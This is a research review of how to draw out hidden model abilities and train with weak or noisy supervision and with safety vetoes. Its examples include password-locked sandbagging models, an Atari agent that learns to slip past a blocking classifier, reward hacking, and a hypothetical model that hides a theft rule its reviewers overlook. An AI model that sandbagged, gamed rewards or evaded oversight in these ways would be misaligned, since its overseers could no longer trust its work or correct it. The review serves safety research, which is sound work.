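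Researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model so little information. Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised performance above that model's own level, but left it well below performance with the password.

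Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good demonstrations, using only a verdict of correct or incorrect on each answer. In each round of one method, the model attempted 640 problems and training reinforced 64 of the best attempts. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 verdicts, the model had recovered most of its hidden skill at writing and criticising code. The method worked poorly in mathematics when the model had been trained to imitate a weak model that hardly ever found a right answer, since there was almost nothing to reinforce. A model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all fail or all pass a veto.

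This is good evidence that one-bit feedback can bring out an ability, but each bit recorded whether the answer was correct. A veto on egregious failures is a far lower standard. Most of the locked model's poor answers would pass it, so training would not discourage them. To bring out the ability, coarse feedback has to measure answer quality at least crudely, as an outcome reward does.

The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to find, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to perform these same tasks well whenever the password appeared. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's abilities exceed those of the people who could demonstrate the task, which is the case that matters most for superhuman systems.

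### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, tested what happens when the evaluator knows less than the model. A small language model stood in for the human evaluator. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

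PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student reaches 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Gap recovered with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
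| Best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed labels up in steps |
| Which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, using true labels to decide when to stop training |

The last row bears most directly on ranking. A weak supervisor's yes-or-no labels brought out much of what the large model knew, while its comparisons brought out little. Burns and colleagues list the difference as an open question. One possible reason is that the benchmark questions have answers that follow from language and common knowledge, whereas preferences between chatbot answers depend partly on the tastes of the people asked. The result offers little reassurance to a developer who needs a reward model for outputs beyond human understanding.

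The result is more encouraging for a veto, which also requires a yes-or-no judgment. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervisors might eventually produce safety classifiers better than themselves. But none of their tasks involved finding deliberately hidden harm, and answering a question about a short passage of text is very different from finding a rounding rule buried in a payment system.

A student can also do badly by imitating its supervisor too closely. With unlimited labels, plain training would teach it to predict what the supervisor would say, errors included, and PGR would fall to zero. On yes-or-no questions, a student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it on 85 per cent of questions, the student can be right at most 85 per cent of the time, even if it is right every time they disagree.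 *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the student's results depend on a good supervisor and on stopping training before the student overfits to the supervisor's labels.

Burns and colleagues saw this overfitting in practice. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. They reduced the problem on the language benchmarks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

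Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but they had little chance to learn what mistakes a small language model makes. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing, by contrast, will probably be very good at predicting human errors. The bank's system might then learn to write what its reviewers would approve, including the hidden rule they would overlook.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

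A developer can usually buy some expert judgements, but never enough. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels at a notional $1 each and unreliable ones at 10 cents. The unreliable labels again came from a small model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

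| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Developers with very small budgets do best buying only cheap labels, and those with large budgets do best buying only good ones. In between, a mixture works best. At a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but about half of the money went to good ones. The cheap labels gave the model a rough idea of the task, and the good ones then corrected that idea.

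The bank's experts have about 300 hours left for ranking. If a careful verdict takes half an hour and a hasty one three minutes, they can produce 600 careful verdicts or 6,000 hasty ones, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the experiment. The experiment's figures favor a mixture of the two when the budget is 600 careful labels. The exact proportions may not hold for payment software, but there is no obvious reason for the experts to spend the same time on every comparison.

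More capable models seem to need fewer good labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 good examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability to answer correctly, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's ability. GPT-4o-mini did well after only 16. Mallen and Belrose call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence, because OpenAI may already have trained that model on similar questions and its fine-tuning service works differently. The trend fits Buck Shlegeris's suggestion that developers should buy fewer labels and spend more on each.

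All of this assumes that somebody can produce a good label by spending enough. Mallen and Belrose took their good labels from published datasets with known answers. But when the bank is choosing between two designs and the right choice depends on the next ten years of traffic, experts cannot produce a correct label today, however many hours they work.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

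Whether noisy feedback does any harm depends heavily on the kind of noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers, the method that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made popular. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, entirely at random. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

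J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A checker that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones has a J of 0.7. As long as J is positive, correct answers earn more reward on average, so training pushes the model in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

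Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent when every reward was correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. Random error can also lower the final result when the developer limits the length of training or how far the model may move from its starting point.

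Systematic errors are different because more data does not cancel them. If a tired reviewer at the bank sometimes clicks the wrong button, the mistakes affect both designs equally and mostly cancel out. If all the reviewers distrust designs based on a permanent log, their labels will be biased against those designs, and collecting ten times as many will only reinforce the bias in the model. Among the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, AI judges that were right 81 per cent of the time or less left a model worse than it had been before training, while judges that were right at least 92 per cent of the time improved it. An error rate of 19 per cent is less than half the rate of random reversals that Qwen withstood, which was 40 per cent. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether feedback is good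 enough.

Wrong labels that resemble the model's own mistakes do an intermediate amount of harm. They lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10 per cent of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Methods that correct for random noise failed on them, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The most dangerous systematic errors are those the model can learn to trigger. In one controlled test, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

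Misses also do more damage in training than false alarms. In an experiment on code, researchers held J at 0.3 and varied only the mix of errors. Performance was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, against 20.8 with a perfect checker. A trainer who has to choose is therefore somewhat better off with a strict evaluator who rejects some good code than with a lenient one who accepts bad code.

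### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

In 2025 Shao and colleagues rewarded a model at random, the extreme case of noisy feedback. According to Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards.

The result does not carry over to other models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. The prompt format had probably also made Qwen's starting score too low, so part of the apparent gain may have been recovery from that low score. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

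Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama, so it had very likely seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a model. They thought it favoured habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and doesn't let the model use any information in the rewards.

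Memorisation cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and used them to train published snapshots of OLMo-2 from throughout its pretraining. Early snapshots barely improved even when correct answers were rewarded. Later ones learned from correct rewards but gained little from random ones. Snapshots taken after the developers switched to a final mixture of high-quality and task-focused text sometimes made large gains from random rewards.

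In the most telling experiment, two neighbouring snapshots were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later snapshot had been pretrained on only 5 billion more tokens (pieces of text) than the earlier one's nearly 3.9 trillion, but the extra tokens came from the new mixture. When both trained on the later snapshot's answers, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from pretraining.

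Luck plays a large part in such training. Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, so each run reinforces whatever happened to be rewarded. The later snapshot's best run with the earlier snapshot's answers rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one snapshot still rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it never passed 23 per cent.

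These experiments support the idea that some abilities need hardly any feedback to appear. They also make it harder to prove that a particular kind of feedback works. If a bank's model improved after training on hasty reviews, the bank could not conclude that the reviews caused the improvement unless it had also tried training on random ones.

A model can also supply its own feedback. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, describes an algorithm in which a model labels a set of examples and resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct. It then divides the examples into groups, trains on all but one group, relabels the group left out, and repeats. This process keeps labels that can be predicted from the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and similar methods have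 matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It explains that they find the most coherent set of answers, as judged by the model, so they succeed when pretraining has given the model an accurate picture of the task.

If a model's picture of the task is consistently wrong, checking for coherence will not reveal the error. A model that believes the bank may round every transfer down can apply that belief to a thousand cases without contradicting itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem with majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for matching the most common answer. At first, the rewards can be mostly correct even when the majority answers are not. In one study only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer and so rightly earned no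 reward. Over long training runs, however, the model's answers become more uniform and its wrong answers start to agree. In another study the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the model's score on its own test kept rising.

A little outside checking fixes much of this. In one case, checking the majority answer with a formal proof gave almost exactly the same results as training on true answers. In another, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The evaluator has much less to do in these examples, but somebody still has to know some of the answers.

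### Sharpening an ability or adding one

Random rewards revived a dispute about what reinforcement learning does in general. It may add abilities, or it may only make a model use more often what it could already do on a good day. Researchers test this by allowing several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

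A hypothetical model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have an 87 per cent chance of solving the second, which the trained model would still fail.

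In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. With enough attempts, base models solved more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning, and they concluded that the training had mostly sharpened existing ability. Researchers at NVIDIA replied that much longer training produced models that solved some problems their base models had failed at every attempt. Allowing many attempts also makes lucky guesses more likely, which makes the test harder to interpret. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random 256 times has a 23 per cent chance of getting it right at least once.

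Later evidence mostly shows that weak feedback sharpens abilities a model already has, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on self-generated rewards in which 21.6 per cent of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved, although accuracy on a single attempt held steady or rose. Models trained on wrong labels also did worse than their base versions whenever they were allowed more than one attempt. These results do not settle what accurate rewards can do. AlphaGo found Move 37 after a stage of training that rewarded it only for winning. A win in Go is a perfectly reliable signal, and the program could collect it as often as needed.

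Mao and colleagues ask how far training can take a model, and they call what it can attain within a given training budget its reachability. Two OLMo snapshots both started at 3.5 per cent, but with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent. On this view, an ability need not be simply present or absent, because more training or better feedback can take a model further from the same starting point.

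Whether training only sharpens existing behaviors or adds new abilities matters for the veto as well as for ability. If it only sharpens, testers could in principle find the trained model's worst habits by sampling the base model many times, since each would already occur there occasionally. If it adds abilities, the evaluator may have to judge methods that no earlier version ever produced. The present evidence doesn't show which is true of the largest systems, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

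### Abilities nobody can check

Elicitation has worked best where the answer was probably somewhere in the training data. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were trained on plenty of human-level work on the benchmark subjects. Skill beyond any human example would have to arise in some other way and might be harder to elicit. They offer one hopeful counterexample from computer vision. A strong model was first trained on images without labels, then trained to name objects using labels from an old, weak classifier, and it named them considerably better than the classifier did. This shows that a model can have a latent ability that its training data never demonstrated, though naming objects is easy for people.

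Some superhuman skills may not be latent in the model. A model cannot learn from reading how a bank's traffic will grow under conditions that have never occurred, and a developer cannot elicit knowledge that the model lacks. The model would have to acquire that knowledge from experiments or outcomes, and the quality of those outcomes as a reward would then limit what it could learn.

Models may well have more ability than they show on tasks where experts disagree and no test settles who is right, because developers have put most of their training into work that a program can mark. One way to estimate the gap is to assume that a model could do as well on these tasks as it does on comparable ones that have tests. This assumption is cautious for someone worried about dangerous abilities, but optimistic for someone who wants useful research.

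Better grading criteria help only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with medical rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics were based on reference answers and 32.0 when they were not. In another study, a strong judge applied its rubric reliably throughout training, yet judges that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The rubric had left out something that mattered, and applying it reliably could not make up for the omission. Models can also learn to oversell work that nobody can check.

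Developers might instead train on tasks they can grade and hope the ability carries over to tasks they can't. In a forum post on supervising stronger models, Ansh recommends looking for checkable subjects that are as difficult as the uncheckable ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but people have worked on cryptography for longer and are better at judging the results. Ability may carry over more easily from one hard subject to another than from easy questions to hard ones.

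The password experiments give this some support. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject outside the range that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked was not very effective. Whether an ability carries over may therefore depend on how closely the subjects are related in the model, which the developer cannot easily see.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* proposes rewarding how a model investigates, for instance whether it revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. The graders would choose questions on which they had no strong opinions, such as how student loans affect university enrolment. They would only need to recognise good steps towards the right answer, not know the answer itself. Developers could then test the model by withholding all research published after 2020 and seeing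 how much of it it rediscovers.

Critics of the proposal focus on its assumption that the model mostly tries to do its job. One commenter objects that the danger lies in subtly bad work, which is hard to tell from good work, and that finding its faults can take longer than starting again. Another points out that a model could detect when it has moved from questions people can grade to original research, and behave differently. Hiding the difference would mean withholding so much knowledge from the model that it might be of little use as a researcher. Ansh raises the same problem for tests on cryptography, where a scheming model could perform honestly because people can check its answers.

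## Training designs that take reward from outcomes and safety from vetoes

Developers have already built training methods that use one signal to score how well the model has done and another to mark what it must not do. In some of these methods the second signal blocks an output, while in others it only lowers the output's reward. This difference strongly affects how many failures get through.

### Blocking bad moves in Atari games

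The most direct method puts a person between the agent and its environment. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. At each step the agent proposed a move, and the overseer either allowed it or replaced it with a safe one. An allowed move earned the game's usual reward, and a blocked move earned a penalty. The overseer tolerated clumsy play and blocked only moves that a learner should never make.

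Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined their own. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner it had to get through the first level without dying. A person could avert each of these catastrophes at the last moment, so they needed no skill at the game. Preventing the agent from losing a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

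A person watched an agent play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and blocked its forbidden moves. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate those decisions, and it replaced the person for the next 12 to 24 hours. Unlike Christiano's catastrophe oracle, the classifier kept screening moves for as long as the agent played. The researchers set a low threshold for blocking so that the classifier would rarely miss a forbidden move. The resulting false alarms did not visibly harm the agents' learning.

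Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. They caused none in Pong or Space Invaders when overseen, and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for a catastrophic move but could still make it. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty outweighed anything the agent could earn in a whole game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, once an agent had learned to avoid the zone, it no longer received penalties for entering it and gradually forgot to avoid it as training continued. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30 per cent. The agents under the classifier forgot too, and attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 games, but the classifier blocked them. A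 veto that blocks moves can therefore protect against lapses that remain when the veto is used only for training.

Blocking worked less well when the agent had something to gain from a catastrophe. In Road Runner, an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The classifier had probably seen too few positions like that one, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent could get past the classifier without understanding it, because it tried many moves and the reward reinforced the ones that the classifier missed.

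To remedy this, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the classifier, then trained it again, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. In Pong, where the boundary was simple, the classifier even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the zone.

Human labour is a more stubborn obstacle. The time a person must spend overseeing the agent is

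C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

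The better the agent behaves, the longer it takes to train a classifier to oversee it. A developer could shorten the work by seeking out catastrophes or by calling the overseer only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The second method needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, since a catastrophe that happens when the overseer hasn't been called counts as a miss.

### Putting a price on harm

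For chatbots, whose harmful answers can't be marked as a zone on a screen, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the person who blocks moves with a second learned score. Crowdworkers first label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may be judged more helpful and a refusal more harmless.

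The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, C. The labels set the zero point, which comparisons alone can't determine. An unsafe answer should have a cost above zero, and a safe one a cost below zero.

When the crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The slightly lower agreement on safety is mild evidence against the idea that people recognise harm more readily than quality.

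Dai and colleagues begin with a limit on every answer. Training should make the average reward as high as possible while keeping C at or below zero for every prompt and every answer the model might give. That would be a veto in all but name. But reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about every possible answer, so they settle for a limit on the average cost. They then solve

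min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J_R is its average reward, and J_C is its average cost plus an adjustable margin. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much weight harm gets in training. While J_C is above zero, training raises λ, so the model gains more by reducing harm. Once J_C falls below zero, λ falls too, and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

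After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Many of the test prompts were attempts to provoke harm, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower. Still, one harmful answer in about 40 is far from meeting a standard that allows no catastrophes. The cost model also made errors. It classified about 96 per cent of test answers correctly in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the next two, after researchers had added prompts from their own attacks on the model.

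The developer can apply the same kind of penalty without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest R − λC, where R is the answer's reward and C is its cost. A small set of sample prompts determines λ. Suppose λ is 1.5, and the program is choosing between a harmless answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe one with a reward of 9 and a cost of 2. The program picks the unsafe answer because it scores 6 and the harmless one scores 5. A veto would have removed the unsafe answer before the program compared rewards.

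### When a good average hides a bad answer

Limiting the average cost also lets a very safe answer offset a dangerous one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two answers, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half of its answers are unsafe. If the bank scored its payment software this way, a thousand scrupulous reports could offset one piece of code that steals.

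This also happens in practice. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make the model any safer, because it already met that limit.

They solve this by replacing each negative cost with zero before taking the average. The two answers then cost 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and training penalises the model until it stops giving the second answer. An exceptionally safe answer no longer offsets an unsafe one. With this change, 96.08 per cent of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, were safe, compared with 90.58 per cent under Safe RLHF. But the judge in that test was the same cost model used in training. When GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts, the figures were 72.03 and 51.16 per cent. The new method still did better,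 but GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe.

A developer may also be wrong about the average itself, because it comes from a limited sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside for a final test. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then measure the cost of its answers to the reserved prompts. If m answers have an average cost of c and a standard deviation of s, the model passes only if

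c + t × s / √m ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and t is a factor that rises with the confidence the developer wants. If the model fails, the procedure returns no model at all, and the developer can fall back on the old one.

Suppose 4,000 answers have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 8, and the limit is 0. For 90 per cent confidence, t is about 1.28, so the upper bound on the average cost is about −0.84 and the model passes comfortably. Yet if the costs follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of the answers are unsafe. Because the test checks only the average cost, passing it provides very little evidence about the worst answer.

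In 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned a model whose average cost was too high, which is consistent with its guarantee of failing at most 10 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only while users send prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels Dai and colleagues used to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. A limit of zero therefore has no clear meaning on their scale until somebody works out which scores correspond to real harm.

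### Absolute labels and limits on single examples

Comparisons can even interfere with the labels. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out that k answers to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the imbalance grows with each additional answer. Even if all the answers are harmless, the comparisons raise the score of the least harmless one, and in a constructed example they raise it enough to rate that answer unsafe.

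Pandit and colleagues also found that the earlier cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to an answer advising a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because it mentioned picking a lock. They therefore train their own cost model only on absolute labels, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and report that it matches human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues had found that using a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than their mixture of labels and comparisons. The two groups used different classifiers and data, so it is unclear whether a yes-or-no label is enough to train a good safety signal.

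The new method, CS-RLHF, also replaces the adjustable price with a fixed one. Training maximises

J_R − λ × max(J_C, 0),

where J_C is now the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. Below the limit there is no penalty. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, breaking the limit can gain the model at most R_max, so a λ of R_max/ε keeps the best solution from exceeding the limit by more than ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, λ would have to be 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice and rely on experiments to show that it is large enough. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

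Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method, despite having "certifiable" in its name, enforces safety only in expectation and not for each answer. They average the costs before applying the max, whereas Peng and colleagues apply the max before averaging. If the limit is 0.1, a model can give nine safe answers with a cost of 0 and one certain disaster with a cost of 1, and receive no penalty because the average is 0.1. Pandit and colleagues chose this design because they expect training against the single worst answer to be brittle.

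*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses the harder version by giving every training example its own limit and its own multiplier, λᵢ. An example's multiplier rises as long as the model violates that example's limit, so training concentrates on the cases where the model keeps failing. Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because a label is wrong. A second version of the method therefore lets the model exceed a limit, but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so one large violation is penalized more than several small ones with the same total.

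Their safety experiment required a small language model to give a high probability to refusing each unsafe prompt and a low probability to refusing each safe one. Among the worst 5 per cent of test cases, the average violation was 0.09 with their method, compared with 0.31 for a limit on the average and 0.32 for a fixed penalty. On a separate task, ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty improved the typical case but left the worst violations almost unchanged, so a developer could not get the same result just by being stricter.

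The safer model also lost less helpfulness. It refused every unsafe prompt in one held-out set, and its helpfulness score on ordinary requests fell by 5 per cent. Methods with an average limit lost 9 per cent to reach the same refusal rate. A single penalty weight penalizes the model on thousands of easy examples to influence a few hard ones, so concentrating the penalty on the hard ones preserves more helpfulness.

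This comes closest to the limit that Dai and colleagues wanted on every answer, but it covers only the examples in the training set. Hounie and colleagues have experimental evidence, but no guarantee, that the benefit extends to new examples. On prompts from another dataset, a classifier judged 96 per cent of the model's answers harmless. They also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer knows the right response beforehand. A trainer can know that a request for a bomb recipe should be refused, but the bank's request for payment software is innocent, and any harm would be in the code that the model returns.

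### Reward mixes in large models

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a large-scale example of a model gaining ability from outcome-based rewards. The company's 2025 paper in *Nature* describes an early version, R1-Zero, whose reward depended on whether its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and on whether it set out its reasoning in the required format. A program applied both rules, and nobody ranked the answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because they are vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs.

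R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added example answers, a reward for keeping to one language and, for general requests, two reward models. The helpfulness model learned to rank answers for quality from 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had compared. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts whose answers were individually labelled safe or unsafe instead of being compared in pairs.

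DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. This supports the view that a reasoning model can be trained mostly on outcome rewards. But DeepSeek still needed rankings for requests where no program can grade the response.

The safety judgement also covered only some prompts. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its answers received only the matching score. A request for payment software gives no sign of danger, so the tests or the helpfulness model would have scored the code, and neither would have checked it for theft. DeepSeek rated the finished model's own safety as moderate and recommended deploying it with an external filter to do the blocking.

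*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI began training models on whether the answer is safe, instead of whether the prompt is. Earlier models learned to comply fully with requests they judged acceptable and to refuse the rest. This works badly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or an arsonist. If a user asked for the exact current needed to ignite a firework, a model trained this way might supply every detail if the wording sounded innocent and refuse if it did not. Under the new method, the model may answer any request as helpfully as it can within the safety policy, for instance by explaining safe handling and pointing to the manufacturer's instructions.

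During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a cautious one with h = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.5. If s is 0, the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. Under the Lagrangian methods, by contrast, enough helpfulness can always offset some harm. Intermediate values of s let the trainer penalize a minor lapse less than a major one.

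OpenAI compared o3, which it had trained to refuse, with GPT-5, and compared two experimental models, one trained with the old method and one with the new. The new method improved safety on prompts with ambiguous intent, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models more helpful. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can score well, so training gives the model less incentive to refuse without offering one.

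One weakness of the product is that a useless answer (h = 0) and a catastrophic one (s = 0) both earn zero. Christiano's scheme makes catastrophe worse than uselessness by giving it −1. The safe-completions reward also depends on a helpfulness score across the whole range, so it is a quality signal with a veto when s = 0. A grader can probably supply both scores for chatbot answers, but in payment software beyond any engineer's understanding, an undetected theft would receive an s near 1 and barely reduce the reward.

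### Approving each step

In all of these designs, the model can raise its reward by any means that the safety judgement doesn't catch. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead stop rewarding the model for the long-run results of its actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to take steps that lead to high reward later. It can therefore learn a plan whose early steps look harmless and lead to reward only because they set up an exploit. Under MONA, the model is trained on each step using only the immediate reward and an evaluator's approval, so later outcomes don't affect what it learns about that step. The evaluator looks ahead and approves a step if it seems likely to be useful. The approval has to be based on this forecast and not on observed results, because otherwise the model would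 again be rewarded for any plan that produced impressive results.

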